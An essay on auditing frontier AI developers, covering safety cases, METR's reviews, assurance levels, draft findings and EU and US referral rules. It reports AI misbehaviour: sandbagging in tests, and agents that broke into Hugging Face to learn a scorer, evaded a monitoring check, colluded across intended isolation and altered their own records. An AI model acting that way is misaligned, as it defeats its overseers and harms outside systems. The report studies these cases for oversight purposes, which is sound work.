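A model may behave differently in tests than in real use, which weakens some safety claims more than others. A classifier that only scans text should treat a test request much like an identical real one. A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge is more vulnerable, because a model that performs below its ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would look safe.

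Car regulators responded by testing in ordinary conditions, and since 2017 the EU has required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory one. An AI auditor could send the same 2,000 requests twice, once through a normal test system and once from ordinary accounts, mixed in with everyday questions. If the model gave 10 harmful answers in the first setting and 40 in the second, the developer could no longer rely on the first result. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models when the models do not "think" anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor can use realistic samples to check the test scores and designed tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared in use.

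### Challenging a safety case

Some developers organise their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on several smaller claims, each of which depends on evidence and assumptions. An auditor should identify which smaller claims are essential to the conclusion and try hardest to disprove those.

Suppose the developer argues that the classifier misses one harmful request in 200 and that the model refuses nine out of ten harmful requests. It multiplies the two failure rates and concludes that only one harmful request in 2,000 succeeds. The auditor collects 200 requests that got past the classifier and finds that the model refuses only half of them, because wording that confuses the classifier also tends to confuse the model. The true figure is one in 400. Both of the developer's measurements were accurate, but it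 had assumed without checking that the safeguards fail independently.

The auditor should also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. A model that could not help with a weapon and a model that deliberately hid its ability to help might get the same low score on a test of that ability. The score alone then cannot support the claim, and the developer needs other evidence, such as a test after further training designed to bring out hidden abilities.

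METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples of this work. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which lets a reviewer judge whether the redactions hide anything important.

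In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several of the smaller claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether the model acts against its developer's intentions. METR thought the model might have realised it was being tested in some cases. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR used Anthropic's material along with its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from its own unpublished tests, so part of its evidence did not depend on the company.

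METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence for a review, but a regulator assessing a model before release would not have it.

The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was harsher. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. An auditor can reject an argument without believing that the model is dangerous, and the developer may be able to repair the argument with better evidence. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's expected revisions, so readers could see what had changed in response to the criticism.

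Most of these reviews deal with one company's argument, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The report covered the period between training and release, which regulators currently learn very little about.

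### The four assurance levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it. The costs and dates are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
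| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Several model versions through a normal connection, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that need skilled testing, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, compute records, safety cases and interviews across the company | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
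| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

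In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor might find the partial answers by regrading the responses, but would probably take the company's word about the classifier's settings. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the tested system with the one customers use and find the change. An AAL-3 auditor would see the change when it happened. Only AAL-4 is designed to catch a company that gives the auditor's accounts a stricter classifier than everyone else's and falsifies the logs to hide it.

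The higher levels also reduce what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor assesses one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A developer's main product may have excellent safeguards while its own staff use a version without them. Or the public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

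AAL-1 is the realistic standard for most audits now. METR's reviews have included some AAL-2 evidence, such as unredacted safety arguments, but access to a few important documents is not equivalent to months of checking across a company. Arrangements that began in autumn 2026 may come closer. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The dates for the two highest levels were based on large investments beginning soon, and they depend on methods of tracking compute that are still mostly experimental.

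### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

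The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

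For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used a particular shared message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

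METR then checked how complete the records were. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so it put the share of activity it could see at a little over 90 per cent. Any auditor who receives logs from a developer could reconcile them in the same way.

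About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring software. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also put great effort into evading a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on, so the tests affected their behaviour in ways the testers had not planned. Some agents altered small parts of their own records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed other alterations.

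The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. An auditor in the same position should use a model from another developer for at least part of the analysis, and have people check a random sample of its conclusions.

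OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced its decisions about editing and redaction. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a regulator with legal powers would feel much less of that pressure.

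The investigation answered many questions in six days, and it was much better because OpenAI was willing to supply more data. A regulatory auditor would still need to set the dates itself and choose the first sample from the full records. In July, METR had described a broader inquiry that would also ask whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that METR thought such an inquiry could take weeks or months. It would also be expensive, since the credits for this short investigation cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

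### What a developer's internal audit can contribute

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a team could work at an AI developer. The EU's Code of Practice already requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk processes are adequate, but it lets the company decide who.

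The team could audit the models, the systems around them, or the company's decision-making. Gomez and colleagues judge that audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but cost the most, go out of date fastest and are most likely to delay a release. Audits of systems such as access controls and monitoring stay useful longer. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay useful longest. In the invented case, a simple internal check on releases could have found the early signature and the changed classifier within days, whereas an outside auditor might have arrived months later.

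A company can staff its internal audit entirely with employees, hire an outside firm, or employ a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The last option lets employees handle the most sensitive material while outsiders supply skills the company lacks. Gomez and colleagues think it also helps preserve independence.

An outside auditor should read the internal team's reports early, especially any findings that managers have not fixed, and then repeat some of its checks. If the results agree, the auditor can rely on more of the team's work and spend the time saved on new tests. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs. At Boeing, employees who represented the aviation regulator knew about a worrying simulator result and did not report it. An internal team therefore needs a board that will protect it, and the outside auditor should ask to meet the team without managers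 present.

Peer review by colleagues is also useful. Anthropic, for example, published its pilot sabotage report with a review by two of its own researchers. Such reviewers can find errors in the argument, but they are not an internal audit team unless they report to the board and can demand records.

### Staff who talk to auditors

Employees will tell an auditor more if they know what they are allowed to say. A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when they don't know. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation.

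OpenAI said the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. The company denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working with them.

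The researchers dispute this. All three told the Wall Street Journal that they had never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI had not explained in writing what they were supposed to have mishandled. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the newspaper that the access itself was not the problem.

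Part of the argument was about Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones while investigating a leak, and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denied leaking anything. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. METR declined to comment to NPR.

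The public evidence does not establish which account of the dismissals is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and he wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. Such rules would help whichever account is right. Before an audit begins, the developer and the auditor should agree in writing which topics staff may discuss and which channels they may use. The auditor should offer one channel that managers cannot read but that keeps a permanent record, since nobody can check a disappearing message later. If the developer wants to dismiss someone for what they told an auditor, the regulator should be able to review the reasons.

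The list of topics that staff may not discuss with auditors needs care. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures, the basic designs of its models, which it considers too likely to leak. That commercial worry is legitimate, but researchers at OpenAI have warned that new architectures might make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, so banning the subject could hide a serious risk from the auditor. A better rule would let one or two named auditors discuss architecture on the company's premises without taking notes away.

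California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. That list does not include private auditors, so an employee who reports the same danger to one may have to rely on the company's promises not to punish them.

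## Issuing draft findings and hearing the developer's reply

After comparing the compute records, rerunning the tests and interviewing staff, an auditor will have a list of things that look wrong. Some will turn out to be the auditor's own mistakes, because an outsider cannot understand every system at a frontier developer in a few months. Many auditors therefore show the company their provisional conclusions, called draft findings, and consider its reply before making them final.

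### What a draft is for

Auditors issue draft findings mainly so that the developer can correct factual errors. An engineer may see at once that the auditor misread a column in a log or tested an outdated classifier. Correcting the mistake after publication is harder, because people tend to remember the accusation and miss the correction. The developer can also identify passages that should stay secret, such as a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard, which could help attackers.

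The draft stage is also a good time to obtain a commitment from the developer. A developer that knows a criticism is about to be published has a reason to fix the problem first, and the final report can then record what it promised to do and by when.

The two sides risk negotiating the conclusions. The developer knows its systems better than the auditor, has more lawyers, and may decide whether the auditor gets next year's contract. It can ask the auditor to write "weakness" instead of "failure", or to move a serious finding to an appendix, so it usually doesn't need to ask for a false statement. Even METR, which took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, admitted feeling some of this pressure.

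The auditor can guard against this by deciding in advance what a reply can change. It should change a statement of fact only if the developer supplies evidence, and a conclusion only if the facts behind it have changed. It should remove a passage from the public version only for a stated reason, such as security. The auditor should keep every draft, with a list of the changes and who asked for them, so that a regulator can check later whether the developer got a finding dropped without supplying evidence.

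### The parts of a finding

Under the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) standards for auditing American government programmes, a finding has four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. The 2024 revision, which applies to performance audits begun since 15 December 2025, keeps all four. An auditor of an AI developer often won't know the cause until the developer replies. The auditor should also state its confidence in each finding, because much of its evidence will have come from the developer.

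Take the hypothetical developer that declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run on 50,000 chips. Suppose the regulator applies the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP but leaves out recomputation, as the European Commission does. The auditor's draft might look like this:

| Part | What it tells the reader | Draft finding |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Which rule or promise the auditor applied | Developers must declare all compute that counts towards the threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
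| Condition | What the auditor found | The developer declared 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but the auditor estimates 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Evidence | Which records and tests support this | The scheduler log and the cloud provider's invoices both show 50,000 chips in use for 70 days. The auditor assumed 40 per cent utilisation |
| Consequence | Why it matters | If the estimate is right, the law covers the model and the developer has not met its duties |
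| Confidence | How sure the auditor is, and why | High for the chips and days. Low for the total, because the auditor has not measured utilisation |
| Corrective action | What the developer must do, and by when | Supply the speed log and the run's settings within ten working days, or correct the declaration |

Each part of a finding gives the developer something specific to accept or dispute. The criterion lets readers tell a broken rule from the auditor's personal preference, and the consequence helps them tell a trivial slip from a serious violation.

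The developer replies on the eighth working day. It accepts the number of chips and days, but explains that the gap comes from full recomputation, which does not count. It encloses the speed log and the settings and asks the auditor to withdraw the finding. It also asks the auditor to remove the cluster's size from the public version, because competitors could use it to estimate the company's costs.

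The auditor times a short rerun with the same settings and gets a similar speed, which supports the explanation. But the settings file also mentions a later stage of reinforcement learning on another cluster, which the declaration left out. The developer's records put that stage at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor agrees to keep the size of the cluster confidential but refuses to withdraw the finding. The revised version reads:

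> Developers must declare all compute that counts towards the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The developer declared 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP but omitted 6 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, so the correct total is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor has high confidence in the figure for the main run, which the logs, the invoices and a timed rerun support. It has moderate confidence in the figure for reinforcement learning, which comes only from the developer's records. The law does not currently cover this model, but another 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training would bring it to the threshold. The developer must correct its declaration within ten working days and notify the regulator before training the model further.

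The revised finding is much less serious than the draft because the developer's reply included a measurement of utilisation, which the auditor had only guessed, and not because the auditor gave in to pressure. If the auditor had published before hearing the reply, it would have wrongly suggested that the company had broken the law. It would also have missed the reinforcement learning if it had dropped the matter after a friendly telephone call.

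### The European procedure

The AI Act requires the European Commission to hear a developer before fining it, and a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted in July sets out how. The Commission first sends the developer its draft findings, which the EU calls preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission does not have to consider late replies.

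The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters on a page. That allows roughly 39,000 words, so the limit is not severe. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. This exception is sensible because the developer in the example could not fit 70 days of speed logs into 50 pages, but officials will have to check that annexes don't contain legal arguments. The reply must also be correct, complete and not misleading.

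The regulation provides only for a written reply. In EU competition cases, a company can ask for an oral hearing, where its experts can challenge the Commission's case in person. A hearing might help in a dispute over whether a test properly measured a model's abilities, because each side could question the other's assumptions directly.

To prepare its reply, the developer can ask for access to the Commission's file, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. The developer gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions. The developer has to hire these advisers and give the Commission their names in advance. Neither the developer nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with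 national authorities and the AI Act's scientific panel.

Suppose the Commission finds that a developer's classifier is much weaker than a competitor's. The file contains the competitor's test results, which the developer cannot see in full. The developer's outside expert can read them and might notice that the competitor used easier questions. The expert can use this in the reply to the Commission, but cannot tell the developer what the questions were.

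The outside advisers must not be employees of the developer. If, during the investigation or within three years after it ends, an adviser takes a job with the developer or a company active in the same markets, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. These restrictions protect competitors, but they could make suitable technical experts even harder to find.

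Disputes over confidentiality can take up much of the time for a reply. After getting access, the outside advisers have one week to ask for a version of a document that they can show the developer. If the Commission decides to release something that its owner calls confidential, the owner has a week to object. The Commission can then order the release, but must wait at least another week before releasing it. If each step takes one week, together they use up the three-week minimum period for the reply. The Commission can avoid some of this by asking for redacted versions before it issues its findings, and it can also extend the deadline. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from the outside advisers if the likely harm to its owner outweighs its importance to the developer's defence.

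If the reply shows there are no grounds for a fine, the Commission closes the proceedings. It can reopen them if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the developer breaks a commitment the Commission has made binding.

A developer has the right to reply to preliminary findings only when the Commission is considering a fine. The regulation does not require the Commission to send the developer a draft of an ordinary model evaluation. Sending one would still be sensible when the result depends on facts the developer knows better, such as which settings its customers use.

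### The FRONTIER Act: no private draft

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a licensed IVO would send its assessment report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. The bill does not provide for a draft. The developer could not get the conclusions softened before an official read them, and the IVO could not quietly drop a finding after submitting the report.

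The IVO would have to report at least every six months. It would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier clean finding was no longer valid, that its recommended corrective actions would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its response had become inaccurate or misleading. The days in the table run from the date the developer receives the report.

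| Step | Assessment report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate | Within 7 days, so by day 21 | Within 7 days, so by day 14 |
| Developer sends the IVO's opinion and its own report or response to the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |
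| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | By day 30 | Not required |

Two weeks is short but realistic for small corrections, such as tightening a classifier or changing the release procedure. If the IVO recommends rebuilding the company's security, the developer can only describe its plans by then, and the IVO has a week to judge whether they are good enough. The Under Secretary could later order another assessment to check whether the developer had carried out its plans.

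The timetable does not clearly give the developer a chance to dispute the facts. By day 14 the developer must describe how it will implement the recommendations, and the IVO's opinion concerns whether those actions are adequate. The triggers for a supplemental report also do not clearly cover a case in which the IVO has wrongly accused a developer. The first version of the compute finding could therefore appear on the developer's website on day 30, even if the IVO had accepted by day 14 that the finding was wrong. The developer could publish its own explanation, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to validate the finding, but a short correction from the IVO would be quicker.

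The IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, so careful IVOs would probably want to check facts with the developer first. The bill does not forbid this, but if an IVO sent the developer a draft informally, the Under Secretary might never learn what changed as a result. Commerce's regulations under the bill could solve this by allowing the IVO to send the developer factual extracts, without its conclusions, as long as the IVO kept a record of the exchange.

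Disputes over redactions could cause another delay. A federal official, or a state attorney general who has chosen to take part, can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions if they think the developer has removed too much. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and can read the full report in private. The public might therefore wait two months or more for a passage the developer should not have removed, and the bill sets no deadline for restoring it.

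For the annual compliance audit in the same bill, by contrast, the developer would receive the report first and would have 30 days to publish it and send officials a redacted copy. The bill does not prevent the developer from seeing a draft of this report either.

All these deadlines come from the bill as introduced in July and may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Representative Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

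### Audit firms, government agencies and drug factories

American regulators have handled replies in several ways for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It sends each firm a draft report, and the firm has 30 days to respond in writing, or longer if the board allows. The board can revise the draft, and it attaches the response to the final report, leaving out any passages that must stay confidential.

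The board publishes the faults it found in individual audits but at first withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality controls. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, those criticisms stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008, because the firm had not done enough to fix the problems. This was the first time it had published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms.

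Only Congress can change the 12-month rule. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the proposal before the bill became law, so the rule stayed in place.

The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix their controls, but investors may rely on a badly run firm for a year or more without knowing it. A regulator could use a shorter version for AI developers. For example, if a company let managers approve releases before the final test report, the regulator might withhold the criticism for 60 days while the company changed its procedure. It should not withhold a finding about a dangerous model that people are already using.

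The GAO has a better way to keep agencies from negotiating its conclusions. It usually gives an agency seven to 30 days to comment on a draft. By law, it can allow more than 30 days only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. The law also bars it from delaying a report because an agency hasn't commented. The GAO normally prints the agency's letter in the final report and explains where it disagrees with the agency.

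The same law requires the GAO to state any significant changes it made to its findings, conclusions or recommendations because of an agency's comments, and to give its reasons. Members of Congress who requested the report can ask to see the draft while the agency has it. An agency can still persuade the GAO to change a draft report, but any significant change will be disclosed. An AI auditor could adopt this disclosure rule with little difficulty, as long as it kept security-sensitive changes out of the public list.

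The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives companies its criticisms more quickly. If its investigators see conditions in a factory that may break the law, they list them on Form 483 and give it to the company at the end of the inspection. The form states that the observations are not the agency's final decision. Since 2009, the FDA has generally considered a company's response before deciding whether to send a warning letter, if the response arrives within 15 business days.

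The company can start repairs the same afternoon, but the FDA's formal decision may take much longer. The agency finished inspecting the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, in January 2005 and did not send a warning letter until December 2006. In 2012, contaminated injections from the pharmacy caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. A faster letter might not have prevented the outbreak, since the letter concerned other problems, but nearly two years is too long to leave a company without a decision. An AI regulator that hands over observations quickly also needs a deadline for its formal decision.

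| Procedure | Who sees the findings first | Time to reply | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU preliminary findings | Developer | At least 21 days | No set rule for the preliminary findings |
| FRONTIER Act assessment (bill) | Developer and Under Secretary together | 14 days, on corrective action | Redacted report and summary by day 30 |
| Audit-firm inspection | Audit firm | 30 days, or longer if the board allows | Faults in audits at once; faults in quality controls if the firm does not fix them within 12 months |
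| GAO report | Agency, and the members of Congress who requested it if they ask | Usually 7 to 30 days | Final report with the agency's comments and any significant changes |
| FDA inspection | Company | 15 business days | Redacted forms, often only on request |

### Factual disputes and urgent dangers

An auditor can best handle a factual dispute by issuing a draft, allowing a short period for comment, and publicly recording significant changes, as the GAO does. In the compute example, the training had already finished, so the disputed total would not grow while the auditor waited. Waiting ten working days did little harm, and the developer's reply greatly improved the finding. The EU's 21 days are reasonable for a whole case that might end in a fine, but an auditor with one question about a log should not need that long.

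A comment period would be dangerous if the auditor found that the classifier for biological requests had stopped working for every customer, because the model would run without this safeguard while the developer's lawyers considered the wording. The auditor should tell the developer and the regulator the same day what it saw, how it checked and how sure it is, and label the finding as unconfirmed. If the auditor is wrong, the developer's engineers can probably show this within hours.

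The FRONTIER Act is well suited to that case, and an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. In Europe, the Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings if it sees initial evidence of a violation, so it does not have to wait for a reply to preliminary findings. The bill's weakness is that it treats every finding the same way, including those a developer could correct quickly.

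An audit can turn up both kinds of problem, so the auditor should be able to send urgent findings immediately and keep the rest in draft. The auditor must decide which findings are urgent, because a developer would have an incentive to argue that every finding could wait. The regulator should also receive each draft at the same time as the developer, so it can see which findings the developer disputes and what evidence the developer offers. The audit would still benefit from the developer's corrections.

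## Referring cases and imposing penalties

If problems remain after the developer has replied to the draft findings, a private auditor can recommend a penalty or refer the case to a public authority. Only a public authority can fine the developer or take its model off the market. In the EU, the Commission both investigates and fines.

### Choosing an outcome

An auditor can close a matter, require a correction, recommend a penalty, refer suspected deception to investigators, or refer an urgent danger to an official who can restrict the model. The choice depends on whether the problem is material, whether anyone meant to mislead, how soon people could get hurt and how strong the evidence is. No AI law sets out these tests together, but an auditor could combine them like this:

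| Outcome | Materiality | Intent | Urgency | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer an urgent danger | Could cause catastrophic harm | Does not matter | Hours or days | A credible sign of danger, which the auditor can confirm later |
| Refer suspected deception | Any size | Someone seems to have known that a statement or record was false | Before evidence disappears | Specific facts that an honest mistake does not easily explain |
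| Recommend a penalty | Material breach of a legal duty | Careless, or repeated after a warning | Can wait for the developer's defence | Records that prove each part of the violation |
| Require a correction | Material, or likely to become so | Honest mistake | Can wait until an agreed date | A finding that stands after the developer's reply |
| Close | Too small to change the conclusion | No sign of deception | None | Enough to explain the error |

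The auditor should deal with any danger to the public first, before anyone works out whether the developer lied. The auditor can refer a case for suspected deception without proof of a lie, since investigators have more power to look for it, but should have more than a hunch because a false accusation can end someone's career.

In the 50,000-chip example, the omitted reinforcement learning calls for a correction. The total stayed below the threshold, and the developer's own files revealed the omission. Four other invented cases lead to different outcomes:

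1. A developer declares 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for a 100-day run, but the logs show 5.1 × 10^26 because an engineer left out the last two days. The law covers the model either way, so the auditor records the error and closes the matter.
2. A developer's framework forbids any release before the final test report. An auditor warned the company last year that managers were ignoring this rule, and they have since ignored it three more times. None of the models seems dangerous, but the auditor recommends a penalty because the warning did not work.
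3. A cloud provider's copy of a job log lists 12 jobs that are missing from the developer's copy. The file history shows that a manager deleted them the day after an information request arrived. The jobs used too little compute to affect the threshold, but the auditor refers the case anyway, because the timing suggests deception and the developer's other logs are now in doubt.
4. An update has switched off the classifier that blocks biological requests, and testers using an ordinary account obtain detailed weapon instructions within an hour. The developer did not know. The auditor refers the danger the same day and leaves the question of a penalty for later.

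### Separating audits from criminal investigations

The US tax authority, the IRS, also distinguishes between mistakes and deception. A company that carelessly underpays its tax normally owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall. The penalty for fraud is 75 per cent, but the IRS must prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

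Civil tax examiners look for signs of fraud, such as altered documents or a second set of books. If they only suspect fraud, they can ask the taxpayer to explain. Once they have firm indications of fraud, they must suspend the examination without telling the taxpayer why and consult a fraud specialist. If the case meets the criteria for prosecution, they refer it to a separate criminal division, whose agents tell suspects that they do not have to answer questions.

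The separation between civil audits and criminal investigations matters because a civil examiner can compel a taxpayer to hand over records. If examiners could keep using that power after deciding to seek a prosecution, suspects would lose protections that criminal law gives them. The IRS therefore cannot issue a summons to a taxpayer it has referred to the Justice Department for prosecution. In *United States v. Tweel*, a 1977 case, an appeals court threw out evidence because an examiner had let the taxpayer's accountant believe an audit was routine when the Justice Department's organised crime section had requested it.

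A company in the United States has no right to withhold records because they incriminate it, but its employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them personally. This right protects them less if they can be fired for refusing. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank's lawyers. The judge therefore treated an interview that a trader gave those lawyers under threat of dismissal as compelled by the government. A court might treat an auditor's interview with an AI developer's employee the same way if officials had directed the auditor's questions.

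European law raises a similar problem. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the former head of the brewer Guinness had an unfair trial because prosecutors used answers he had been legally obliged to give to government inspectors.

In the deleted-jobs case, the auditor should keep both copies of the log, stop asking the manager for explanations and hand the matter to a separate team. A tax examiner can suspend the whole examination, but an AI auditor may not be able to, because customers are still using the model. The auditor can continue testing the model, since test results do not depend on compelled testimony.

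### Two kinds of referral in the FRONTIER Act

Section 5(p) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would give a licensed IVO one optional route for referrals and one mandatory one.

An IVO could refer any violation of section 5, which covers independent verification, to the US Attorney General and to every state attorney general who had opted in. For example, it could refer a developer that withheld records or misdescribed its corrective action. The duty to publish and follow a framework is in section 4. An IVO that found a developer ignoring its framework would report this to the Under Secretary of Commerce, but the bill does not expressly provide for a referral to the attorneys general. The bill has no referral procedure for the annual compliance auditor.

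Because the developer hires the IVO, referrals may be rare if they are optional. US law gives financial auditors less discretion. If an auditor reports a serious illegal act to a listed company's board because managers have not dealt with it, the board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must resign or send its report to the commission within another business day. An AI law could copy this rule, which lets the company report the finding first but does not let it conceal the finding.

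An IVO must refer a matter to the Secretary of Commerce if it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk because the developer has not adequately controlled its dangers. It must do so as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours after the determination. Time spent debating the evidence before the determination does not count toward the deadline. A danger to 40 people would not trigger this duty on its own, because it falls below the threshold in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

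A developer that violated its duties under section 4 or 5 could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The US Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general could sue for the penalty and for a court order to comply. If both sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause. A large developer that failed to register with Commerce would owe $10,000 a day.

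The bill is less clear about what happens if a developer declines to follow the IVO's recommendations. It penalises late or misleading reports about corrective action, but leaves it to later regulations to specify when the action itself is mandatory.

### Emergency orders

Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could act without an IVO's referral, and the power would cover developers of every size. An order could be narrow, such as a ban on using the model without a working classifier.

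The Secretary's first order would be provisional and based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The table shows the slowest timetable the bill allows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
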